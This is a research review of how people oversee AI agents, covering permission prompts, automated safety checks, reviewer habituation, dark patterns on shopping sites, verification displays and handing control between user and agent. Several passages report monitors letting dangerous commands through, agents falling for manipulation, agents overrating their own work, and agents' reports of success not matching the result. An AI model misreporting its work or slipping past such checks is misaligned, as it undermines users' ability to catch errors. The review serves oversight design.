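Prompts also lose their effect. Gomes and McPeak argue in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading permission requests carefully after seeing enough of them. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The gap suggests that users think harder about plans than about single steps, but it doesn't prove that they approve requests carelessly, since most commands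 are harmless and some people probably reject a plan only to refine it.

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these prompts with an automated check by default, citing a study in which the check blocked 89% of dangerous commands and human testers blocked 13.6%. In October, it announced that most of its Claude apps would make the same change.

### How 17 developers oversee their agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, report interviews from the summer of 2025 with 17 developers who used coding agents at work. They found four forms of oversight:

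- Control set in advance. One developer keeps a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete. Another just uses the default settings.
- Joint planning. Developers draft a plan with the agent and split the work into small pieces. When the agent keeps missing the point, one of them writes the crucial bit of code and has the agent build on it.
- Live monitoring. This was rare. One developer skims the agent's explanations to see whether its actions match them, and others notice only when a run takes oddly long.
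- Later review. One developer reads and approves every line, because colleagues rely on them to know how the code works. Another lets the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

The developers interviewed put in most of their effort before and after the agent's work, as the fourth view recommends. But they mostly gave their agents small tasks, which one developer said took between a few dozen seconds and a minute. Tasks that short leave little to monitor, so the interviews don't show that limits and later review are enough for a task that runs overnight.

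Many of the developers' limits were also unreliable because they were only instructions to the model. One developer complained that the agent sometimes follows its instructions and sometimes goes off "on a tangent". Summer Yue's instruction not to delete anything was this kind of limit. The program surrounding the model can enforce limits more reliably, but someone has to maintain them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring.

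Users tend to loosen enforced limits until they restrict very little. In June 2026, by Anthropic's count, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. For 5%, the rule covered any command. Another 43% had allowed something like "run any Python program", which is nearly as permissive.

Some of the developers also took shortcuts when they reviewed the work later. They assumed the agent had done what its plan said, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. One released a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after checking that the lines "looked legit".

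Reviewers may also get laxer with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on GitHub. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, in which case approving more of it was reasonable.

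### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Claude Code's users change their habits with experience. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

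Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy: newcomers check each action beforehand, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. That's plausible, because someone who approves every step can reject the bad ones and has less need to interrupt. The Decoder was less impressed, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often" (the increase is four turns in a hundred).

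These figures show a different style of oversight, but they don't show that it is better. They include interruptions when the agent was doing nothing wrong. In 32% of cases users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in some others users had all the help they needed. The figures are also averages over many people, so those who approve everything may not be the ones who interrupt. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings pushed newcomers towards approving each step.

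The number of interventions alone is a poor measure of oversight, because a fall and a rise may both be good signs. Among Anthropic's own staff, it fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents that fall as good news, and the rise among experienced users as a sign of active monitoring.

Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the tasks may have differed between the two groups. The comparison also leaves out people who approve everything and rely on interrupting the agent in time.

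### How far developers resemble other device owners

Developers don't represent ordinary device owners well. Of the 17 developers interviewed, 13 had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. Someone who orders groceries through an agent once a week will take years to get as much practice as those users get in one week.

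The work differs even more than the people do. A developer can run code, test it, compare it with the previous version and throw it away before anyone else sees it. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes software unusually easy to oversee. A user can't test a hotel booking that way, or take back an email to the landlord once the agent has sent it.

Experienced developers skim, accept defaults and trust the agent in areas they don't know well, so people checking a shopping cart probably will too. Products for ordinary users should therefore come with sensible limits already set, and the result should take only a few seconds to check.

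### One lasting record of the task

*Calm Agent* starts from the observation that a task may run for hours while the user gives it a few seconds at a time. In this design, the software keeps one lasting record of each task, written as T = ⟨G, C, S, A, H⟩. If the user asks for background music while writing, the record might contain:

| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| G, the goal | Quiet music for writing |
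| C, the constraints | No vocals |
| S, the observed state | The current track, playing |
| A, the available actions | Pause, change the volume |
| H, the history | What the agent has done so far |

The user can work with this record in three ways. "Delegate" means setting or revising the goal in words, such as asking for jazz instead. "Adjust" means using a control, such as the pause button. "Check" means just looking at the record. The agent updates the same record as it works, so a returning user doesn't have to reconstruct the task from a long chat. The pause button stays where it was when the music changes to jazz. If the agent needs an answer, its question stays attached to the task until the user comes back.

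A prototype called Orvlet shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen, which opens into a card with controls. *Calm Agent* includes no user study, so it gives no evidence that the design saves people attention or helps them catch more mistakes. The examples are also harmless: music, clocks, a countdown, share prices and a count of GitHub stars. Constraints such as "at most $60" would matter much more for a grocery order, and the surrounding program would have to enforce them.

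### Governing the result instead of the steps

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, turn such limits into something software can check. Their prototype, TaskVM, records what the user wants to change, what must stay the same, and what the apps currently show. Suppose the user wants to postpone a project briefing by a day without touching a flight they have already booked:

1. TaskVM reads the apps' screens and lists the relevant facts beside a live view of the apps.
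2. The user enters the new date for the briefing and marks the flight as protected.
3. The agent changes the calendar entry and the announcement to the team, using ordinary clicks and typing.
4. A separate verifier, which has no access to the agent's reasoning, examines a new screenshot.

The task counts as complete only if

observed ⊨ desired and observed ⊨ preserved

where ⊨ means "satisfies". A new briefing date with a changed flight is therefore a failure, even if the agent reports success. The verifier can still be wrong. In the tests it ran on the same model as the agent, so the two could misread a screen in the same way. It also can't see beyond the screen, and a page that confirms a cancellation doesn't prove that the airline has issued a refund.

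The user can pause the task and edit the record at any point. TaskVM then discards any action that the agent was still preparing under the old version. For recovery, it sorts actions into three classes:

| Class | Example | What TaskVM can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversible | Text typed into a draft | Undo it |
| Compensatable | A message with the wrong date | Send a correction |
| Irreversible | A completed payment | Mark it as final |

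Before a rollback, the user sees which steps TaskVM can restore and which effects will remain. This is less misleading than a plain "Undo" button, which would suggest that the team never received the wrong date.

In an automated test, TaskVM met every requirement on 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for the same model working directly from screenshots, but TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long. Three extra tasks are a small gain for that much time. However, TaskVM also restored the earlier state in four of six attempts, which the simpler agent had no way to do.

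Yang and colleagues then had 37 people supervise recorded runs, once with TaskVM and once through a chat. People rated their control over recovery at 5.56 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.63 with the chat, and their trust at 5.54 and 4.36. Eleven people used rollback with TaskVM, 17 times in all, mostly in tasks that didn't call for it. Only two used it with the chat.

Their interventions were no more successful, with 18 of 35 ending correctly under each interface. This tie is hard to interpret because 36 of the 37 people succeeded with exactly one of the two interfaces. If each result were a coin toss, that would happen less than once in a billion studies. Something in the set-up probably decided the outcome, perhaps which task people got with which interface. The study is good evidence that TaskVM raises perceived control, but it doesn't show whether effective control improves.

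Fourteen participants came back to try TaskVM with a live model on tasks of their own. One added a question for a colleague partway through a task, and the agent delivered the question after finishing the original task. Four reported problems such as endless retries. The participants rated the workload low, at 15.5 out of 100, but the study had no other interface for comparison, and those who returned had already benefited most in the first study.

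### Actions that later review can't undo

Checking the cart in the morning doesn't help if the agent paid overnight and the shop doesn't give refunds. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But if those actions were spread evenly, a task of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. About half of the actions classified were in software engineering, so the irreversible share may well be higher for an agent that shops and sends emails.

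Supporters of the fourth view can reply that the user doesn't have to permit these actions, because the program can bar them or hold them for approval. Claude Code's automated check has a category of actions that it should never approve, such as sending code or passwords to an outside site. To take one of those actions, the user has to run it personally or switch the check off. In the grocery order, the agent could fill the cart overnight but wait for the user's approval in the morning before paying. This borrows a checkpoint from the third view, but a user is more likely to read a single request in the morning than the fortieth request in one evening.

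The reply works only if the software recognises the action in time. In Anthropic's own test, the automated check let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. For payments, a limit outside the agent is safer, because a card capped at $60 stops a larger order even if both the agent and the check misread the page.

Many actions are also reversible only for a limited time. If the shop accepts cancellations until 6 a.m., a user who first checks at breakfast can't undo the order. TaskVM's three classes don't include a deadline, but an interface for ordinary users should include one. It could show "You can cancel until 6 a.m." next to the order, and hold the order back if the user is unlikely to look before then.

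## Do users notice when they should step in?

A takeover button helps only if the user notices in time that they need it. The four views differ in when the user has to notice. With a stop key or a separate workspace, they must spot a problem while the agent is working. If the agent asks the user to step in, it chooses when, but the user still has to see what is wrong. With limits set beforehand, problems are left to be noticed in a later check.

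*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly documented failures of AI agents, counting chatbots as agents. In 152 of them, nobody noticed the error before it affected later steps or other people. One coding agent wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 apps shipped with it. In 60 failures, which may overlap with the 152, the problem was visible but there was no real chance to stop it. The agent was leading the task in 54 of these. The counts don't show how often users miss errors, because an error that nobody ever notices can't get into a public record.

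The most serious failures may also be the hardest to notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users rated short descriptions of 23 kinds of failure. The kinds they judged most serious, such as an agent getting around security restrictions, tended to be those they expected to be hardest to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Because they were rating written descriptions, they may be wrong about what they would notice in practice.

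Requiring users to watch an agent doesn't ensure that they notice when to step in. OpenAI's Operator had a "watch mode" that required supervision on sensitive sites, but *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) warns that users may get complacent or distracted, as drivers do in self-driving cars. Recordings such as CowCorpus show when people stepped in but not what they overlooked. To find that out, researchers need tasks in which they already know where the problems are.

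### Manipulative websites

Dark patterns are interface designs that trick or pressure people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share personal data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 sample websites, each with one dark pattern, and tested agents alone, people alone and people supervising an agent.

Four of the six agents were models each connected to a browser (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The other two, Claude Computer Use and Operator, were products made for operating computers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each fell for six of the 16 patterns. Claude Computer Use fell for two and stopped to ask the user at four. Operator fell for none and stopped to ask at five.

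Some of this success was luck. GPT-4o avoided a product with a manipulative description because it picked the first item at a reasonable price. No agent explicitly recognised a dark pattern in more than six tasks, and recognising one didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed a duplicate item that the shop had slipped into the cart but checked out anyway.

Tang and colleagues then recruited 22 people, who didn't know the study was about dark patterns. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching a recording of it at work. They could pause the recording, let it run to signal approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent. The table shows how often they avoided the dark pattern, in percent. The averages give each of the 16 patterns equal weight.

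| Dark pattern | Alone | Supervising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra item added to the cart | 70.0 | 100.0 |
| Consent box already ticked | 33.3 | 80.0 |
| Consent box with confusing wording | 45.5 | 81.8 |
| Data sharing as a condition of subscribing | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Data sharing buried in long terms | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| Pop-up demanding that the user register | 40.0 | 25.0 |
| Average of all 16 patterns | 72.0 | 84.5 |

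Supervisors did better on ten patterns, equally well on four and worse on two. The paper reports an improvement on 14, which includes the four ties. Each figure is based on roughly 11 people, so one person's decision changes it by about nine percentage points. Some of the failures may have been deliberate choices. Participants could avoid the condition attached to subscribing only by giving up the subscription, and several said they didn't mind sharing their data.

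Supervisors got better results even though they noticed manipulation less often by their own account, reporting none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. They did better partly because they often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Operator's caution probably helped too, since none of the manipulations had worked on it when it was tested alone.

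Supervisors did worst on the five patterns where Operator, tested alone, had stopped to ask. This suggests that pausing at the right moment isn't enough, because a user who returns to a registration pop-up and thinks it's normal will approve it.

### Narrowed attention and who should start a handover

Supervision narrowed people's attention to whatever the agent was doing. Four participants admitted they had looked only at the product Operator selected, and two had looked only at the tab it opened. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then went back to the site and realised the bags might be too small.

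Following the agent also took effort. The screen showed the agent's plan as text beside the browser, and eight participants said they switched back and forth between the two and often missed actions. Thirteen had to guess the reasons for the agent's choices, for instance that it had picked a product because it was the cheapest. Working out the agent's reasons leaves people less attention for the page. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly found that an agent's displayed reasoning helps only when people can keep up with it.

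Tang and colleagues conclude that neither the user nor the agent should have sole responsibility for starting a handover. Users miss the moment to step in if they have to spot it themselves, and an agent that always has to ask wears them out. They propose "mixed-initiative handover", in which the agent invites the user to step in when it is uncertain or suspects manipulation, and the user can still take over at any time. The agent would mark on the page what it had read, which options it had considered and what looked suspicious. For the grocery order, it might highlight a pre-ticked subscription box beside the eggs and ask whether to leave it ticked.

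They didn't test this proposal, which depends on the agent knowing when it is uncertain. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a model judged finished coding work by an agent built on the same model. It predicted success 73% of the time on average, but only 35% of the work was correct. Prompting the model to look for bugs instead of confirming that the work was correct reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. This prompt is worth using, but much of the gap would remain, so the agent's invitations to step in can't replace fixed checkpoints.

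### Confident programmers and hidden flaws

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some knew that they checked less than they should, and one called this a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others realised it only afterwards. One said that when they were busy, they "might not even realize" they were working mindlessly. Another noticed only when the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

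The researchers then gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a silent flaw, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks required before submission. In the remaining two, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

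One task was to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds. The flawed code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Programmers couldn't hand in code that failed the checks, so visible failures forced them to look closer. Silent flaws didn't, and programmers fixed only 28 of 71. Most of them had done some checking:

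| What the programmer did | Tasks (of 71) |
| --- | --- |
| Checked anything beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the flaw | 35 |
| Recognised the flaw | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The programmers fixed the other two flaws without such targeted checks. They most often missed flaws because they relied on generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five tasks, the programmer had evidence of the flaw on the screen but didn't understand what it meant.

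Programmers were usually confident even when they missed the flaw, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left it in. In the hardest task, only one of 12 programmers found the flaw, yet average confidence was 4.08. Most of those who missed it would therefore have said yes if the interface had asked "Are you sure?"

Asking users how thoroughly they checked may be more useful. People rated themselves as more thorough on tasks where they caught the flaw (4.14 out of 5) than on those where they missed it (3.49). But people use such scales differently, so a rating was informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings. An interface could more simply ask what the user has checked and list what nobody has checked.

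### Gaze, pulse and the effect of a visible failure

A device might detect lapses in attention that people don't notice themselves. Dissanayake and colleagues had the programmers wear smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. Neither device reliably detected lapses. At first, people seemed to move their eyes less when they caught a flaw. But among the 16 people who caught one silent flaw and missed the other, their gaze came to rest more times per minute in the task where they caught it. The watch's measures didn't differ between caught and missed flaws, or between correct and flawed code. The pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use.

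Time was a better clue. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the flaw and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the difference must be time spent fixing it. They also went without typing for more of the time when they fixed the flaw (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An interface that treats an idle keyboard as a sign of inattention could therefore interrupt people when they are checking most carefully.

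A visible failure seems to make people more careful, but only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent flaws that came right after a task that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

The effects of feedback may last longer. Halfway through, participants saw how well their first three solutions had worked. Their success rate with silent flaws then rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often, but they aimed their checks better. Practice may explain part of the gain. Their confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, so they got better at finding flaws but not at judging whether they had found them. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), people who solved problems with AI also overrated their ability to spot wrong solutions,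 even in the last of three rounds.

An agent could give similar feedback by telling the user about past mistakes, for example that the shop had replaced the eggs in last week's order and the user had approved it.

### Records of what the agent did

The programmers could inspect the code itself, but someone who returns to a finished web task depends much more on the agent's record of its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied such records in Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent operates a browser and runs code. Each record contains the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

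In a first study, 12 people used the system on several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price it couldn't find, and only three of those users noticed. People found the record long and repetitive. One decided "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the official website.

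The researchers then made three shorter displays by hand and asked 12 people, eight of them from the first group, to judge finished answers:

| Display | What it shows | Wrong answers found | Average time on wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps, in order | 39% | 427 s |
| Citation | A short written explanation, linked to screenshots | 52% | 294 s |
| Specification | Requirements, ticked if met, and the assumptions the agent made | 65% | 542 s |

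People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely, because a sensible sequence of steps can still contain a wrong price. The specification makes the user compare the result with the request and can also show what the agent failed to find. But each display came with its own three questions, so the differences may be due to the questions. People also took longest with the specification and often went back to the full record to understand it.

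### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

For the final test, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full record. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red cross meant something contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary record and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong.

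Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which looks like a small improvement. The published percentages and ratings imply the counts in this table, which show where it came from:

| | Ordinary record | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when catching an error (out of 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
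| Confidence when missing an error (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the new display, people caught exactly as many errors as before and caught them about 40 seconds faster, but they also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. While using it, they were more confident when they missed an error than when they caught one. A designer who had measured only speed and confidence would have considered the display a success. The study was small, and the confidence interval for the increase in misplaced confidence ranges from almost no effect to a very large one.

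The ticks may be part of the cause, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect. They were based on the agent's own account, so the user saw a green tick even if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement. An interface should show a tick only when separate software has checked the item, as TaskVM's verifier tries to do. For other items, it could link to the evidence and let the user judge.

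### Which errors people catch

In all three studies, people were good at catching errors that clashed with what they expected to see. Every supervisor dealt with the extra item in the cart, and programmers couldn't miss a failed check. People reviewing Magentic-UI's answers often checked the arithmetic, where mistakes are easy to recognise.

They were much worse at catching errors that left the result looking normal:

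- Supervisors overlooked terms buried in a long text and products the agent hadn't selected.
- Programmers overlooked requirements that the supplied example didn't test.
- Reviewers overlooked guesses and assumptions, such as whether the family lived in Washington State, where residents pay a different price.

People also relied on signs that had little to do with whether the work was right, such as passing checks or a sensible-looking process. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues relied on similar signs.

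None of the displays reliably helped people find more errors. The list of requirements and assumptions is the most promising, because it shows the guesses that people otherwise overlook. For the grocery order, it could include "You asked for 12 eggs; the cart has 12 boxes of 12" and "The shop had no oat milk, so I chose soy". Both lines are specific enough for the user to disagree with, unlike "Order ready".

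### Short tasks and older models

All three studies used short tasks, and participants knew that researchers were watching, which probably made them more careful than they would be at home. But it wasn't their money or their code, and one programmer said the tasks felt too unimportant to check much. In Tang and colleagues' study, participants supervised by watching a video and never took over a live agent. The reviewers in the final Magentic-UI test had about five minutes per answer, and everyone in those studies worked at a large technology company.

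The models are also old. Tang and colleagues tested Operator and models from 2024 and early 2025. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used GPT-4o for the three short displays and GPT-5 for the final test. Dissanayake and colleagues don't name the model behind their coding agent, but this matters less because they planted the flaws themselves.

Newer models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones tend to be less obvious. Mittal and colleagues found that failures to follow instructions fell from 31% of the failures reported on Reddit in January 2025 to 21% in June 2026, though these shares of complaints don't show how often agents fail. Dark patterns may be an exception to the improvement. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), dark patterns worked on agents more than 70% of the time, compared with 31 to 33% for people, and worked better on larger models and on those that reason at length. That result predates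 the 2026 models. *SusBench* (2025), which inserts dark patterns into 55 live websites, would be a good way to repeat the test on them.

When agents make fewer errors, people have less reason to watch them. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* tended to step back as they grew more confident in the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a similar warning from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, that greater autonomy makes casual oversight harder and tempts users to do less of it. Users today therefore probably meet fewer errors than the older experiments suggest, but may miss a larger share of them.

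Researchers could find out by having people use a current agent for their own errands over several weeks. With the participants' general consent, the researchers would occasionally plant a harmless mistake, such as the wrong brand of milk, and record whether the participants noticed it before paying.

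## After a takeover, does the agent stop and resume correctly?

Noticing a problem in time helps the user only if the takeover works. The agent has to stop without leaving problems behind, then resume from what the user left on the screen instead of from its old plan.

### One takeover, step by step

Suppose an agent is booking a hotel room in Lisbon for 14 to 16 May. It has entered 13 to 15 May by mistake and is about to click "Reserve" when the user notices. The takeover then goes like this:

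1. The user presses "Take control".
2. The surrounding program cancels the agent's pending click or lets it finish. It should also discard the rest of the batch, because those actions assume that nobody else touches the page.
3. The user corrects the dates, signs in to the hotel's site and picks a cheaper room.
4. The user hands control back. In Gemini Agent this takes two taps, "End control" and then "Resume", according to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*.
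5. The program captures the screen again, and the agent works out what has changed and what is left to do.

The second step is harder than it looks. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* raises the question of whether an agent should abort at once, finish its current step or roll back, and leaves it open. For the hotel booking, the answer depends on the moment at which the user takes over:

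| The agent is ... | Stop at once | Finish the step | Undo the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| halfway through typing a date | Half a date stays in the form. | The form is complete, and the user can edit it. | The old date comes back. |
| about to click "Reserve" | Nothing reaches the hotel. | The hotel books the wrong nights. | There is nothing to undo yet. |
| waiting for the site to respond to the click | The user can't tell whether the booking went through. | The user waits a moment and sees the result. | The agent has to cancel the booking, perhaps for a fee. |

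Stopping at once is the best default, because it never adds a new action. The agent could still finish typing a date it has half entered, since that takes a fraction of a second and does no harm. Undoing should be the user's choice, because it requires more clicks by the agent when the user wants it to stop. If the booking request has already reached the hotel, the interface should warn that the booking may have gone through, so that the user doesn't book a second room.

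### Takeovers that get stuck

Some takeovers fail before the agent has anything to resume. In August 2026, a MacStories reviewer tried the new sign-in feature of ChatGPT Work, whose agent uses a browser on a remote computer. *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that ChatGPT sometimes asked the reviewer to take over when they couldn't, because the interface had frozen or the login panel didn't appear. But on an iPhone, the reviewer took over and solved a CAPTCHA, and the agent then collected the requested data.

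Resuming can fail too. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, tried to continue from where it was before the takeover, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* warned that the agent might have to set up the run again or repeat its request for a takeover. In Bytebot, which operates its own desktop, a task gets stuck if the user leaves its page without releasing control, according to Bytebot's *Takeover Mode*. A reminder after a few idle minutes would prevent that.

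Users may also misunderstand what the agent is asking them to do. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people who were new to agents try Operator and Manus, another agent with a "Take Over" button. Operator repeatedly asked people to take over and sign in to Google Slides when it was making slides. Some thought they were being asked to make the slides themselves, and one complained that "you're throwing the job back at me". Others hesitated to send Manus a message while it was working, in case it lost its progress. Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one technical failure. When Operator failed, it generally froze without an error message, so people often didn't realise it had failed.

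When an agent asks the user to take over, it should state the one thing the user has to do and what it will do next, as in "Please sign in. I'll make the slides after that." The interface should also show whether the agent is waiting for the user or has crashed.

### Recording the user's steps or keeping them private

An agent can most easily learn what the user changed from a record of the user's actions. During a takeover, Bytebot logs every click, drag, scroll and key press in the same format as the agent's own actions, and also takes screenshots. For the hotel booking, the log would show the new dates and the cheaper room. It could also contain the user's password if they typed it during the takeover.

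Bytebot warns users not to enter anything they don't want captured. For signing in, it offers a separate "Desktop" tab where it records nothing. This works for a login the user expects, but not for one that appears halfway through a booking.

OpenAI made the opposite choice with Operator. The agent asked users to take over when a site required a password or payment details, and OpenAI promised in *Introducing Operator* (2025) that it wouldn't collect or screenshot what they entered. Operator therefore had no record of what the user had done. In the launch demonstration, transcribed in GoTranscript's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the presenter took control of a grocery cart, added eggs and then told Operator. He explained that users "don't really have to" do this, because Operator could look at the last screenshot and guess what they had done.

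Such a guess can easily be wrong. A new screenshot shows the corrected dates if they are still on the page, but not a phone number that the user changed two pages earlier. It also doesn't show why the user made a change. If the user originally asked for a sea view but then chose a cheaper room without one, the agent may treat that choice as a mistake and undo it.

The makers of current products are often vague about what they record:

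| Product | What happens to the user's input during a takeover |
| --- | --- |
| Bytebot | It logs all input and takes screenshots. |
| Operator and ChatGPT agent (both withdrawn) | They took no screenshots. |
| ChatGPT Work's cloud browser | A secure sign-in form keeps the username and password from the model. OpenAI doesn't specify what happens to other input. |
| Gemini Agent | Google tells users to take control for passwords and payment details, but doesn't specify what it records. |

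Privacy can be even harder to protect when an agent works in the user's own browser. Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely* warns that Claude takes screenshots of the active tab when the user opens its side panel, and can see anything visible in that tab. Even if a takeover is private, the agent takes a new screenshot when it ends, which may show a card number left on the page. It is safer to clear or submit such details before handing back control.

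According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the secure form sends the password straight to the remote browser, and the agent then continues in the signed-in session. As a compromise, a program could handle all secrets this way and record everything else the user does. Before the agent resumes, the interface could show a short summary such as "You changed the dates to 14–16 May and chose a cheaper room. Continue with this room?" The user could then correct any misunderstanding.

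Hiding passwords isn't enough, because a diagnosis on an insurance form can be as private as a card number. Users also need a switch that stops all recording, and after they use it, the agent should ask what they changed. Recording to teach the agent can be a separate feature, such as Record & Replay, which OpenAI added to Codex in June 2026. The user demonstrates a workflow for the agent to reuse. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) advises users to keep secrets out of these recordings.

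### InterruptBench: changing the request halfway

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested whether agents can adapt when the user changes the request during a task. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, uses 165 tasks on copies of five kinds of website: a forum, a site for sharing code, an online shop, the shop's administration pages and a map. Each task comes in three versions:

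- **Addition:** the user leaves out a detail and supplies it later.
- **Revision:** the user gets a detail wrong and corrects it later.
- **Retraction:** the user includes an unnecessary condition and drops it later.

The initial request and the later message together always amount to the original task, so the correct answer stays the same. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the messages, and the researchers checked them by hand. They first let the agent run to the end on the initial request. Then they replayed the first 60% of that run, inserted the message and let the agent continue.

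The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of six models from 2025 completed. The single-message figures are calculated from the published task counts. In the last column, the agent received three messages of mixed types.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction | Three messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.2 | 53.9 | 51.5 | 41.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.2 | 41.2 | 38.8 | 41.2 |
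| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.2 | 37.0 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.7 | 26.1 | 29.7 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3 | 26.7 | 26.1 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 21.8 | 17.6 | 19.4 | 13.9 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that handling interruptions remains a bottleneck even for strong models. The single-message results don't establish this, because the study has no run in which the agent receives the complete request at the start. Opus failed almost half the tasks, but it might have failed just as many without an interruption. In the comparison runs, the agent got only the first request, which was incomplete or mistaken, and unsurprisingly did much worse. Every model completed less than 5% of the revision tasks without the correction.

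The last column is better evidence because the tasks and final requests are the same as in the other columns, but the information arrives in more pieces. Opus, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral all did worse with three messages than with one, while Sonnet and Haiku did about as well. Repeated changes therefore seem to hurt some models' performance, although the later messages may simply have left them too few steps to finish.

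After an addition, the average number of actions changed by one at most, but Haiku generated 44% more tokens (word fragments), compared with 8% more for Opus. Much of Haiku's extra text went into tasks that it failed with or without the message. After a retraction, all six models needed fewer actions than in the comparison runs, probably because they no longer had to satisfy a needless condition. Most successes came within about ten actions of the message, so an agent that hasn't succeeded by then should probably ask for help.

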